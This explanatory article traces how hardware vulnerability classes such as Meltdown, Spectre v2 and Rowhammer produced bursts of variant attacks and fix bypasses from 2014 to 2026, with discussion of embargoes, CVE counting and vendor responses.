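# Bursts of variant attacks after a new vulnerability class is disclosed

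## What a burst of variants is, with the background on processors and memory

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two security flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors of most computers then in use. Both let a program read data it should not have been able to access. According to *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020), specialists expected more versions of Spectre but thought Meltdown was a one-off. That changed in August 2018, when a related attack called Foreshadow appeared, and many more attacks of the Meltdown type followed. Computer memory has a similar history. Rowhammer, an effect in which heavy use of one row of memory changes bits in the rows beside it, became public in 2014. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) recounts that within about five years, attacks based on Rowhammer had reached personal computers, cloud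 servers and mobile phones.

Anyone who fixes a new kind of flaw has to judge how many variants of it remain. Developers of AI systems have to do the same when they patch one observed failure. The best-documented examples come from processors and memory.

A vulnerability is a flaw in hardware or software that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent. Vulnerabilities form a class when they share an underlying cause, such as the use of data before a permission check has finished. A variant is an attack that belongs to an already disclosed class but differs from the first published attack. A burst is a marked rise in the rate at which researchers publish variants after a class is first disclosed. Because a burst is defined by publications, it can reflect how hard researchers are looking as well as how many variants exist.

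### How a processor leaks what it has cancelled

A processor works much faster than main memory can supply it with data. *Spectre Attacks*, by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, explains that a value from memory often takes several hundred clock cycles to arrive. Modern processors use the wait to work ahead. In out-of-order execution, the processor starts an instruction as soon as its inputs are available, even if earlier instructions are still waiting, and later makes the results final in the program's original order. In speculative execution, the processor continues past a branch, a point where the program's path depends on some value, before that value has arrived. It predicts the direction from past behaviour and follows the predicted path, sometimes for hundreds of instructions.

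Some of this work turns out to be wrong because the prediction fails or an earlier instruction raises an exception, which signals that it attempted something illegal or impossible. The processor then discards the results and restores its registers, the small stores that hold the values in use, and the program continues as if the cancelled instructions had never run. Researchers call these instructions transient and the process transient execution. Designers had assumed that it was safe because the processor discarded the results.

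That assumption fails because of the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Cancelling an instruction does not remove the copies it brought in. Programs cannot look up what the cache contains, but they can infer it by timing their own reads, because data arrive noticeably sooner from the cache than from main memory. Suppose that one transient instruction reads a secret byte, which has 256 possible values, and that the next reads from one of 256 separate places in memory, determined by that value. After the cancellation, the program times a read from each place, and the one fast read reveals the byte's value. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a known value, 84, in place of a secret. The instruction that used the value came after an exception and never officially ran, yet only page 84 of the 256 pages of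 memory was fast to read.

Cache-timing attacks existed before 2018. On their own, they reveal information about a program's behaviour, such as which memory it has used. Transient execution let attackers obtain the data itself, and Canella and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the new attacks from the old.

Meltdown applies the method to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to all of the machine's memory. For speed, operating systems kept the kernel's memory within every program's address space and relied on a permission bit in the hardware to keep programs out. A vulnerable processor checks permission while it fetches the data, and transient instructions can use the data before the processor acts on a failed check. The processor then raises an exception and discards the result, but the trace in the cache remains. The original paper, *Meltdown*, submitted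 on 3 January 2018, reported that the attack worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Lipp and colleagues later listed most Intel and VIA processors, all IBM Power processors and some Arm ones as vulnerable, and AMD's as not vulnerable. They could read memory at 3.2 to 503 kibibytes per second, depending on the machine. Some of the same researchers had already devised a software remedy, KAISER, against an earlier kind of attack. It takes the kernel's memory out of the programs' address space, so a premature read cannot reach it. The researchers regarded KAISER as a stopgap until new hardware arrived.

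Spectre exploits wrong predictions. The attacker first trains the branch predictor so that a victim program transiently runs instructions that it would not run in correct execution, and leaves a trace of its own secrets in the cache. In variant 1, the processor mispredicts the outcome of a safety check, such as whether a position lies inside a list, and reads past the end of the list before the check is complete. In variant 2, it mispredicts the destination of a jump, and transient execution continues at a location the attacker has chosen. KAISER does not help, because the victim is allowed to read the data. The full paper, by Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), has the same date as the Meltdown paper. Kocher and colleagues found the flaw in every processor with speculative execution that they tested, including designs from Intel, AMD and ARM.

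Expectations for the two attacks probably differed because of how their causes were described. Kocher and colleagues presented Spectre as a class from the start. They traced it to a combination of widely used design features, not to an error in one component, and included a section on variations, although nobody needed them yet. They also warned that fixes aimed narrowly at one code pattern would probably fail. Meltdown looked more like an ordinary mistake, which some manufacturers had made and others had avoided. But Lipp and colleagues found that their test with a known value also worked on Arm and AMD processors on which Meltdown failed. Those chips also carried out instructions past an illegal access, so they shared one ingredient of Meltdown. This should have counted against seeing Meltdown as a mistake limited to some manufacturers.

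### Rowhammer

Rowhammer breaks the separation between programs by altering data, without needing to read it. Main memory consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, which store each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows. To read or write data in a row, the chip activates the row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh every row before its data is lost, restoring the charge in the capacitors. For DDR3, the first memory generation that Rowhammer affected, the usual refresh interval is 64 milliseconds.

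As manufacturers packed the cells more tightly, activating one row began to disturb the rows next to it, making some of their cells lose charge faster than normal. A single activation is harmless, but if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose its value before it is refreshed. The program can do this by reading only its own memory, without access to the row where the bit changes.

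Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 DDR3 modules from three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, or 85%. That share depends on the ages of the modules tested, because most of those without errors were among their manufacturer's oldest, while every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the most sensitive of three modules studied closely, errors began at 139,000 activations within one refresh interval, about an eighth of the maximum possible.

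The obvious remedies had limits. The controller would have had to refresh the worst modules almost eight times as often to eliminate their errors, which would have reduced speed and used more energy. Common error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, but Kim and colleagues found words with two, three and four vulnerable bits. They also thought a heavily used row probably affected only its immediate neighbours, though they could not rule out effects farther away.

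They had produced the errors with an ordinary, unprivileged program on Intel and AMD machines, and suggested that an attacker might take over a computer this way, but they left the attempt to others. Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used products, published the first working attacks in 2015. In a passage quoted by eWeek, the Google researchers wrote that manufacturers may have thought Rowhammer "only a reliability issue". Industry had known of the effect since at least 2012, when Intel filed patent applications on it. Chips have since become more vulnerable. Mutlu (2023), a co-author of the original study, wrote in *Retrospective* that around 10,000 activations flip a bit in the newest chips when they have no protection.

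### Three kinds of variant

A same-cause variant exploits the known cause through a different component or trigger. LazyFP, which Julian Stecklina and Thomas Prescher published in 2018, exploits the same kind of late permission check as Meltdown, but it reads floating-point registers instead of kernel memory. Finding such a variant proves that the hidden population, the undiscovered flaws of a class in a system, contained at least one more flaw when engineers repaired the first.

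A fix bypass is an attack that works even though the fix for an earlier attack is in place. Memory vendors advertised DDR4, the successor of DDR3, as free of Rowhammer because its chips contained target row refresh, a set of mechanisms that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. Frigo and colleagues confirmed that 42 recent modules withstood all the known attack patterns, then flipped bits in 13 of them with new patterns. Because the electrical effect was the one already described in 2014, the result is evidence against the fix and does not count as another independent flaw.

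A transferred attack is a known attack adapted to a kind of hardware or software that nobody had attacked that way before. For example, Rowhammer spread from personal computers to phones. Transfers lengthen the list of exposed products and show that more people have the necessary skill, but they provide little evidence about whether the machines attacked first have other flaws.

Some attacks fit two of these descriptions. Meltdown-BND, named by Canella and colleagues, gets past an instruction that checks whether a value lies within bounds, which makes it a same-cause variant. It is also a transfer, because it was the first demonstration of a Meltdown-type effect on AMD processors, which the original attack had not affected. The mix of variants in a burst still matters for the response. Transfers mean that other products need checking, and same-cause variants are the reason to search the same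 product again. If a burst contains ten bypasses, the fix needs replacing, however few flaws lie behind them.

### Embargoes and CVE numbers

Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and agree to an embargo, under which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while engineers prepare a fix. Kocher and colleagues called this process unusually complex for Spectre because it involved so many parties and products. During the Meltdown embargo, according to Lipp and colleagues, the developers of Windows, Linux and OS X all built versions of KAISER. A publication date therefore often marks the end of an embargo and can fall months after the discovery. Flaws found at different times can be published on the same day, and the people who publish a variant soon after the first disclosure may have known about it before that disclosure.

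Counting variants is harder still. The usual unit is the CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The American non-profit MITRE started the catalogue in 1999 so that everyone could refer to a flaw by the same name. Authorised organisations, many of which make the affected products, assign the numbers to reported flaws. Meltdown received one number and the original Spectre two, one for each variant.

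The catalogue is meant for tracking repairs, and the number of entries can be lower or higher than the number of flaws. Undiscovered flaws have no entry, and a manufacturer may fix the same defect in several places under one number. But one design error can get several numbers because different components need separate repairs, or because a bypass of the first repair gets its own number.

Even when the mechanisms are known, the number of variants also depends on how the attacks are classified. An earlier naming scheme, which Canella and colleagues describe, gives each Meltdown-type attack its own name based on the fault that triggers it and the place the data leak from. Their 2020 paper sorts the same attacks into three groups by what goes wrong inside the processor: a permission check that comes too late, the use of an intermediate value that was never valid, or the use of stale data from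 an earlier operation. Meltdown falls into the first group and Foreshadow into the second. Foreshadow is therefore not a variant of Meltdown if the cause is defined this narrowly, but it is one if the cause is defined broadly as the use of data before the processor has finished checking the access.

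## Foreshadow and the data-sampling attacks that followed Meltdown

According to the website *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven reported a second flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, the date of the Meltdown paper. The flaw had a cause closely related to Meltdown's, and the team had worked independently of the Meltdown researchers. A second team, from Israel, the United States and Australia, reported the same flaw on 23 January. The public learned of it in August, so Intel had evidence that Meltdown was not a one-off seven months before outsiders did.

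The attacks that followed fall into the three groups that Canella and colleagues later distinguished. Attacks in the first group exploit late permission checks, as Meltdown does. The forbidden access would be legal for other code, such as the kernel reading its own memory. Researchers found the same delay in several other permission checks. Transient instructions could read privileged system registers, ignore memory segment limits on AMD processors, and bypass Intel's protection keys, which restrict access to chosen parts of a program's memory.

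These variants needed separate repairs, which *Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, 2020) lists. Intel used new microcode, the updatable control code inside a processor, to stop attacks from reading system registers. Operating systems dealt with LazyFP by no longer leaving one program's floating-point values in the registers when another program takes over. KAISER had a gap, because on Intel-compatible processors a few privileged memory locations must stay in every program's address space, where Meltdown can still reach them.

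### Foreshadow, August 2018

Foreshadow belongs to the second group, the incorrect use of intermediate values, and it depends on how a processor translates addresses. Each program has its own virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables maintained by the operating system. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4 kibibytes, and each page has a table entry with a physical address and several control bits. Meltdown gets around the supervisor bit, which reserves a page for the kernel. Another, the present bit, records whether the page is in memory. When the operating system moves a page to disk, it clears the present bit. The remaining bits of the entry then have no defined meaning for the processor, and the operating system may leave the old address there, set it to zero or store its own data.

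Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow-NG*, describe what happens when a program reads from such a page:

1. The processor finds the present bit cleared and abandons the translation. Intel calls this a terminal fault.
2. It still forms a physical address from the leftover bits and looks for that address in the first-level cache, the smallest and fastest cache.
3. If the cache holds data for that address, the processor passes the data to the instructions that follow.
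4. The fault then takes effect, but as with Meltdown, those instructions have already left a trace in the cache.

Weisse and colleagues suspected that Intel had let the cache compare addresses in parallel with the translation to save time. In Meltdown, the processor uses a correct address before enforcing the permission, while in Foreshadow it treats the contents of a non-present page-table entry as an address. Canella and colleagues stress that the latter is wrong at every privilege level, so fixing only the supervisor check would have left Foreshadow working.

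KAISER failed for a similar reason. It leaves a Meltdown attacker with no address that leads to the kernel's data, but a Foreshadow attacker does not need a valid entry. The leftover bits can point anywhere in physical memory, which all the software on a machine shares. According to Weisse and colleagues, specialists had generally believed that strictly separate address spaces were enough to stop Meltdown-type attacks. Foreshadow showed that this separation, though still necessary, was not enough.

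How much an attacker could read depended on who controlled the leftover bits. An ordinary program has to accept whatever the operating system left in the entry. If that is zero, the program can reach only data at the start of physical memory. A virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, is far more dangerous because its operating system writes its own page tables and can put any address in them. Normally the processor translates that address a second time, under the control of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. After a terminal fault in the first translation, the processor skips the second and treats the customer's address as a real physical address. A malicious customer could therefore read anything in the first-level cache, including the data of other customers whose virtual machines used the same processor core.

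The university teams had started with a different target, Intel's SGX technology. SGX keeps a program's data in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. Meltdown does not work on enclaves, because a forbidden read of an enclave raises no exception and returns a dummy value. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, showed that a terminal fault comes before this substitution, so the real data reach the transient instructions. They extracted the key a computer uses to prove to others that it is running a genuine enclave. Because these proofs do not identify the computer, one stolen key was enough to fake any number of enclaves until Intel revoked it.

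While investigating the reports about SGX, Intel itself found two variants that work against operating systems and virtual machines. This was variant analysis, a search for other flaws with the same cause as one just found. The reported attack threatened only enclaves, but Intel's variants threatened the kernel and the separation between cloud customers.

To block Foreshadow, operating systems now change the address in a non-present entry so that it points to memory that does not exist, for which the cache can hold no data. Hypervisors empty the first-level cache before they hand a core to a virtual machine. They also have to avoid running software from customers who do not trust each other on the same core at the same time. The alternative was to turn off hyper-threading, the Intel feature that lets two programs use one core at once, but this was unattractive because Intel had advertised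 the feature as raising performance by up to 30%.

### Data sampling, May 2019

The repairs for Meltdown and Foreshadow both assumed that an attacker has to supply an address, directly or through a page table. The third group of attacks removed that requirement. On 14 May 2019 an embargo ended on several of them, which Intel calls microarchitectural data sampling. University researchers had named their versions RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout. All three read from small buffers that hold data on its way through the processor:

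- The line fill buffers keep track of requests that the first-level cache could not answer, and hold the data as it arrives. They also carry data that the cache is writing back to memory. RIDL and ZombieLoad leak from these buffers.
- The load ports handle reads from memory. RIDL leaks from them as well.
- The store buffer holds writes that have not yet reached the cache. Fallout leaks from it.

A processor is supposed to take data from a buffer only if the data belongs to the requested address. Vulnerable Intel chips did not always enforce this when a read could not complete normally, for instance because it caused a fault or the processor had to restart it. The read then briefly received whatever was in the buffer, possibly another program's data. In *RIDL*, van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues conclude that the processor may do this without checking any address. For ZombieLoad, Canella and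 colleagues suspect more specifically that the interrupted read continues with part of a physical address left over from an earlier read. They call the whole group "use-after-free", after a common software error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed.

Page tables do not prevent these attacks because they control which addresses a program can use, and the attacker's address does not affect whose data come out of the buffer. The address can even be one that the program is entitled to read. Fallout differs slightly, since the processor does compare the read with recent writes, but at first it uses only part of the address and passes the data on before the full comparison fails. Canella and colleagues place Fallout among the attacks that use stale values, but they also describe its false match under incorrect intermediate values. The three groups are useful for describing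 the causes, but an attack can fit more than one.

Van Schaik and colleagues tested twelve Intel processors introduced between 2008 and 2018, and all of them leaked data. Three AMD processors did not leak. The attacks worked with the standard fixes for Spectre, Meltdown and Foreshadow enabled. Emptying the first-level cache, one of the fixes for Foreshadow, could help the attacker, because data leaving the cache may pass through the line fill buffers.

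The attack is also less convenient without an address, because the attacker has to pick the secret out of all the data that passes. In a demonstration on Linux, van Schaik and colleagues needed 24 hours to recover 21 unknown characters from the file that holds encrypted passwords. Against another virtual machine, they recovered 16 characters in the same time. The channel itself was much faster, and they measured 30 to 115 kilobytes per second with a program that sent data on purpose, on processors that had the TSX feature described below. They called the password attack a first attempt and expected to speed it up.

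Intel's main fix this time was a microcode update that made an existing instruction also overwrite the buffers. System software can run that instruction before the processor moves from one program to another. This fix was broader than the earlier ones because it works whichever trigger the attacker uses, though it depends on the overwriting being complete and on the update reaching every affected processor.

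### TSX asynchronous abort and the embargo dispute

On 12 November 2019, the RIDL team disclosed TSX asynchronous abort, another way to leak data from the processor buffers that RIDL had targeted. TSX is an Intel feature that lets a program combine several operations into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. When the processor aborts a transaction, some of its instructions keep executing briefly. If one of them reads memory, it can pick up stale data from those buffers, just as a faulting read can.

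TSX asynchronous abort worked on Cascade Lake, a new generation of processors that Intel had described as not vulnerable to data sampling. Intel had therefore provided no microcode fix for them in May and supplied one only in September. Canella and colleagues note that one version of ZombieLoad also worked on these chips, although they contained hardware fixes for both Meltdown and data sampling. TSX asynchronous abort is a same-cause variant because it triggers a known leak in a new way, and on Cascade Lake it is also a fix bypass.

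In an addendum to their paper, van Schaik and colleagues dispute that the November attack was new. They say they sent it to Intel in September 2018 as part of their original report, and Intel's security team overlooked the programs that demonstrated it. The May fix therefore addressed only part of what they had reported. At Intel's request, they left the explanation out of their May paper and held back their test programs, because a second embargo now applied.

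They also reported that the fix was defective. On several processors, the changed instruction overwrote the buffers with old data that could itself be sensitive, so an attacker could still read data across security boundaries, even with hyper-threading turned off. In their tests, the microcode that Intel released later in 2019 did not correct the defect.

A third embargo ended on 27 January 2020, when the team published two more variants. In one, data being pushed out of the first-level cache leaked through the line fill buffers. The team's May 2019 paper already included an experiment showing this, although they had removed a sentence saying that a proper fix would have to empty the whole cache first. The other variant exposed values from vector registers, which hold several numbers at once, even if the program had never written those values to memory. The researchers said it required changing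 one line of a program they had given Intel in May 2019. They considered neither variant particularly novel and called both "more RIDL".

In its statement in the RIDL paper, Intel says it shared the details with makers of operating systems, hypervisors and processors so that they could develop and test fixes, and that all parties agreed to secrecy until 10 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2019. Intel does not mention the overlooked programs there. The researchers report Intel's position that the defective instruction was a problem only on its Skylake processors for personal computers. The account of what Intel missed therefore comes only from the researchers, though they give exact dates for the submissions. They also say that the ZombieLoad team independently sent Intel a demonstration of the cache variant in May 2019.

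If the account is right, Intel had received demonstrations of most of the attacks published in May 2019, November 2019 and January 2020 by the middle of May 2019. The later publication dates therefore show how long Intel took to recognise and repair what others had reported, and are a poor guide to how fast researchers were finding flaws.

### Load value injection and later attacks

Load value injection, published in 2020, uses the same hardware behaviour in reverse. In Meltdown and its successors, the attacker's own read goes wrong and receives someone else's data. In load value injection, the attacker makes a read by the victim program go wrong, so that the victim briefly works with a value the attacker planted. The victim's transient instructions then reveal its secrets, much as in Spectre. Canella and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of Meltdown-type behaviour can be reversed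 in this way.

The existing fixes were designed to stop attackers from reading a victim's data, rather than from planting values in its computation. Clearing the buffers after the victim has run is too late, because the whole attack takes place while the victim is running. Newer Intel processors return zero instead of forbidden data, which stops the original leak, but a zero that the victim did not expect is also a planted value. The load value injection paper demonstrates an attack on enclaves that works with such zeros. A complete software fix would have to make the processor wait after nearly every read from memory, and the survey of defences by Canella and colleagues calls the slowdown prohibitive.

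Intel changed its tools for building enclaves but argued that load value injection was impractical outside SGX, because an attacker has little power to cause faults in someone else's program. Canella and colleagues partly support this. An operating system normally resolves a fault so that it does not recur, and an attacker who uses a wrong prediction to get around that may be able to steal the data with Spectre alone. The objection is weaker for enclaves, because the attacker may control the operating system. A processor that never passed on a value from a failed read would be safe from both Meltdown-type attacks and their reversed forms, so load value injection adds less to the count of hardware defects than its separate name suggests.

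Downfall, published in 2023, again obtained stale data from Intel processors, this time through an instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory.

| Published | Attack | Trigger | Where the data leak from | Fix already in place | Did it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2018 | Foreshadow | Read from a page marked not present | First-level cache | KAISER | No |
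| 14 May 2019 | RIDL and ZombieLoad | Read that faults or has to restart | Line fill buffers; load ports for RIDL | KAISER and the Foreshadow fixes | No |
| 14 May 2019 | Fallout | Read whose address partly matches a recent write | Store buffer | Hardware fix for Meltdown | No |
| 12 November 2019 | TSX asynchronous abort | Aborted transaction | Several buffers, including the store buffer | Hardware fixes in Cascade Lake | No |
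| 27 January 2020 | Cache eviction variant of RIDL | Read while the cache is pushing data out | Line fill buffers | Overwriting of the buffers, as updated in 2019 | No |
| 2020 | Load value injection | Fault or similar event in the victim's read | The victim's own data, after a planted value | Clearing of buffers; zeros in place of forbidden data | Not fully |

### The common cause and what was visible in January 2018

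All of these attacks start with a read that the processor will later have to cancel or repeat. Until then, vulnerable chips let other instructions use a value they should not have. Canella and colleagues, in their survey of defences, describe this behaviour as deliberate, which fits the designers' belief that cancelled work was harmless. Such an assumption can shape many parts of a processor, so it is more likely than a slip in one circuit to produce a family of flaws.

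The fixes addressed only part of this cause. KAISER removed the entries that Meltdown used, and the Foreshadow repairs removed usable addresses from other entries. Even the 2019 fix, which overwrote the buffers, allowed the failed reads to continue and only tried to ensure that they exposed nothing valuable.

Some of the later attacks were foreseeable in January 2018. Weisse and colleagues observe that researchers studying Meltdown had considered only the supervisor bit, although Intel's manuals documented other bits that also cause a page fault. Anyone who tested each of them would have tried the present bit, which Foreshadow exploits. Two teams had in fact reported Foreshadow to Intel before the end of that month.

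Leaks from the buffers would have been much harder for an outsider to foresee. For many of the buffers, Van Schaik and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether they existed, and had to work out their behaviour by experiment. Intel had the designs, and when university researchers reported the store-buffer leak in January 2019, it replied that it already knew about it. In January 2018 it would therefore have been reasonable to forecast that more Meltdown-type flaws existed, and Intel was in a far better position than anyone else to say where they were.

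Counting the variants would still have required testing each trigger on each kind of chip. On the Core i9-9900K, a processor from 2018, van Schaik and colleagues found that page faults no longer caused the leak, but aborted transactions and reads that crossed certain memory boundaries still did. In 2019, researchers systematically classified the attacks, which led them to others that had been overlooked.

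## Spectre version 2 and the repeated bypassing of its fixes

Meltdown and its successors depend on reads that vulnerable chips handle wrongly, so manufacturers can design new chips that handle them correctly. Spectre v2 is harder to remove because it exploits branch prediction, which works as intended and gives processors much of their speed. Canella and colleagues considered turning speculation off entirely but concluded that this would slow processors too much. Manufacturers therefore kept prediction and tried to stop attackers from influencing it. From 2022 onwards, researchers repeatedly defeated these fixes, and they published two more attacks in August and September 2026.

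### How an attacker chooses where the kernel goes

Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination. An indirect branch takes its destination from a register or from memory, so the processor has to predict it. The kernel contains many such branches. The processor also has to predict the destinations of return instructions, which send it back to the code that called a routine, because those destinations are stored in memory too.

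The predictions come from records of earlier branches. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper from MIT, describe several stores that hold these records:

- The branch target buffer records where the branch at a given address went before.
- The branch history buffer summarises the route that the program took through its latest branches. On Intel processors it allows different predictions for the same branch, depending on how the program reached it.
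- The return stack buffer holds return addresses. Each call adds one, and each return uses up the newest.

Intel and AMD build their predictors differently. According to Oracle, this is why an attack does not always affect both companies' processors and why the processors sometimes need different fixes.

The predictor identifies a branch by a shortened code computed from its address or history, so two different branches can share an entry. In the original attack, the attacker's program repeatedly runs a branch that shares an entry with one in the kernel. When the kernel reaches its own branch, the processor follows the attacker's entry and transiently runs existing kernel code that the attacker chose. This short piece of code, called a disclosure gadget, reads memory and leaves a trace of the value in the cache.

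### The fixes and what they assume

Google proposed retpoline, a software fix that Linux and Windows adopted by default on affected machines. It replaces each indirect jump or call with a short sequence that ends in a return. A call just before the return puts a harmless address on the return stack buffer, and any speculation goes to that address until the processor knows the real destination. Retpoline relies on the processor predicting returns only from the return stack buffer, and on the harmless entry still being on top when the return runs. AMD first recommended a simpler method, an instruction that makes the processor wait before each indirect branch, but switched to retpoline after this proved insufficient.

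Newer processors isolate the branch predictor in hardware. Intel calls its version enhanced indirect branch restricted speculation (eIBRS), and AMD has an equivalent. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) quotes the claim that eIBRS works by "preventing less privileged modes from specifying the predicted targets of indirect jumps". This isolation assumes that nothing outside the kernel affects the kernel's predictions and that attackers cannot use the kernel's own branches to train the predictor.

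Flushing uses a command called the indirect branch predictor barrier, which is meant to stop code that ran before it from affecting predictions made after it. Flushing works only if the hardware discards the old predictions and software issues the barrier at every boundary where it is needed. Because the barrier is slow, operating systems avoid issuing it every time a program calls the kernel.

Early on, specialists had low expectations of these defences. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) reports tests of several Spectre defences in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and concludes that none gives comprehensive protection. A year later, Canella and colleagues expected that stopping every Spectre attack in practice would remain an open problem for the foreseeable future.

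### The bypasses of 2022 to 2025

Branch History Injection, published in 2022, bypassed eIBRS. The hardware kept destinations trained by programs separate from those trained by the kernel, but programs could still influence the branch history. An attacker could shape that history before entering the kernel to make one kernel branch use the prediction of another. The attacker could no longer choose an arbitrary destination, so they needed a gadget at a place the kernel had already jumped to. The original attack got around this limit with eBPF, a Linux facility that lets programs load small, checked programs into the kernel. Specialists at first considered the attack infeasible on systems that deny eBPF to ordinary users.

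Retbleed, from the same year, defeated retpoline by attacking its assumption about returns. On Intel processors, a long series of returns can empty the return stack buffer, and some designs then take a prediction from the branch target buffer, which an attacker can train. On AMD processors, a collision in the branch target buffer had a similar effect. Canella and colleagues had described the Intel weakness in 2020, along with the remedy then in use, which was to fill the return stack buffer with harmless entries whenever the processor entered the kernel. Retbleed showed that filling it once was not enough. The next fix for Intel chips tracks call depth and refills the buffer when it runs empty. AMD's next fix, jmp2ret, sends all kernel returns through a single return instruction and cleans the predictor's entry for that instruction whenever the processor enters the kernel.

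In 2023 Inception defeated jmp2ret. A processor predicts branches before it has decoded the instruction, so it can predict a branch at an address where there is none. On AMD processors, Inception used phantom calls of this kind to put an attacker's addresses on the return stack buffer while the kernel was running, after the cleaning. AMD replaced jmp2ret with safe RET, which puts a harmless entry on the buffer immediately before every return.

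Native BHI, published in 2024, showed that Branch History Injection does not need eBPF. The researchers wrote a tool, InSpectre Gadget, that searches kernel code for usable gadgets and takes into account which values an attacker can control. They used gadgets in the kernel's own code to read kernel memory at 3.5 kilobytes per second. Systems that had seemed safe since 2022 because they restricted eBPF had therefore been exposed. Intel then recommended clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel, with a software loop on older processors and a hardware setting on newer ones.

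In the same year, Wikner (2024) reported in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that the barrier failed to flush certain return predictions on two Intel core designs, Golden Cove and Raptor Cove. The cause was faulty microcode, and Wikner demonstrated the effect with an attack from one program on another.

Researchers published three more bypasses in 2025:

- Training Solo makes the kernel train its own predictor. The branch that does the training and the branch that goes wrong both belong to the kernel, so even perfect isolation from user programs does not help. Some of its attacks used classic BPF, an older and simpler relative of eBPF that remained available to ordinary programs. Intel recommended clearing the history after such code has run and introduced an instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history.
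- Branch Privilege Injection exploits a delay in Intel's predictor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)* gives the start of the original abstract, which explains that predictors associate each prediction with a level of privilege. The predictor updates its records some time after a branch has run. An attacker can use the delay to train predictions for the kernel despite eIBRS.
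- VMScape applies the method to cloud computing. The security company Kaspersky notes that earlier attacks of this kind assumed an attacker who already controlled software on the host, the machine that runs the customers' virtual machines. VMScape works from inside a virtual machine, because the processor separates the predictions of guest and host imperfectly. It leaked 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 design.

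Some of these failures count more heavily against the fixes than others. Branch Privilege Injection and the faulty barrier are errors in implementing a sound rule, and correcting them can restore the protection the manufacturer promised. Training Solo is more serious because the rule itself was too weak. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on formally verified protection, similarly attributes the repeated bypassing of Spectre defences to a mix of causes, including implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions.

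### TONTOU, August 2026

Trujillo and Yan examined what the existing fixes have in common. Most of them clean or isolate the predictor before the kernel uses it, and depend on it staying clean in between. This gap can be a long stretch of code if the cleaning takes place on entry to the kernel, but it is only two instructions with safe RET, AMD's fix for Inception. The researchers call attacks on the gap TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use". By their definition, Inception and some of the Training Solo attacks had already exploited it. Trujillo and Yan showed that safe RET has the same weakness.

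Their attack uses interrupts, which make the processor leave its current task and run kernel code called a handler, for instance when a timer expires or a network packet arrives. Engineers had regarded interrupts as harmless to the predictor because the handler is part of the kernel. But ordinary programs can set timers, and if one expires during the gap, the handler's branches change the predictor after the cleaning. On Intel processors, this can give two kernel branches matching histories, so that one uses the other's prediction. On AMD processors, the researchers combined the interrupt with Inception. Phantom calls in the handler put the attacker's address on the return stack buffer, and the interrupted return then used it.

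They tested AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 4 and Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake, all with the default protections on. In a test module they added to the kernel, the attack caused a wrong prediction in 0.75% of attempts on Zen 2, 0.22% on Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Cascade Lake Refresh. It never did so on Zen 4, where Inception normally leaves the top entry of the return stack buffer intact, although the paper describes a condition under which an attack might still succeed. To check the cause, the researchers disabled the final read only in attempts where an interrupt had occurred, and the effect disappeared.

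Earlier work had found that the hardware setting Intel recommended after Native BHI completely turned off history-based prediction in the kernel. With this setting, the researchers' test produced no wrong predictions on Raptor Lake, but to their surprise it produced some on the newer Arrow Lake. They suspect that Intel implemented the setting differently in newer chips. If so, a fix tested on one generation may offer less protection on the next, even under the same name.

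Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack only for Zen 2. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory to make attacks harder. They found that location in all ten attempts, in a median time of about nine minutes. They then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97% accuracy. In another experiment, they searched memory for the file that holds the hash, or scrambled form, of the administrator's password. They found it in five of ten runs, which took 18 minutes on average.

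At that speed, an attacker would need about a century to copy all 16 gigabytes of the machine's memory. But an attacker who knows where a hundred-character hash is stored could copy it in less than 20 seconds. About one byte in twelve would be wrong, so the attacker would have to read the hash more than once.

The researchers informed AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and Arm on 21 April. AMD told them that it planned a change to the Linux kernel, and Digital Trends reports that AMD has since released it. Arm classified the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. Intel paid the researchers a bounty but told them that no new fix was needed because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), a security announcement dated 10 August, adds that Intel considers the behaviour related to Branch History Injection and to training within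 one level of privilege, both of which its existing guidance addresses, and that it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors.

Intel is right that the paper contains no complete attack on an Intel chip. Such an attack would need a gadget at a destination the kernel already uses, and the attacker would have to control the right registers when the processor reached it. Trujillo and Yan reply that earlier research found both in the Linux kernel. They add that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections do not stop the attack. Branch History Injection supports their argument, because it also seemed to depend on something ordinary attackers lacked, and a search of the kernel found it two years later.

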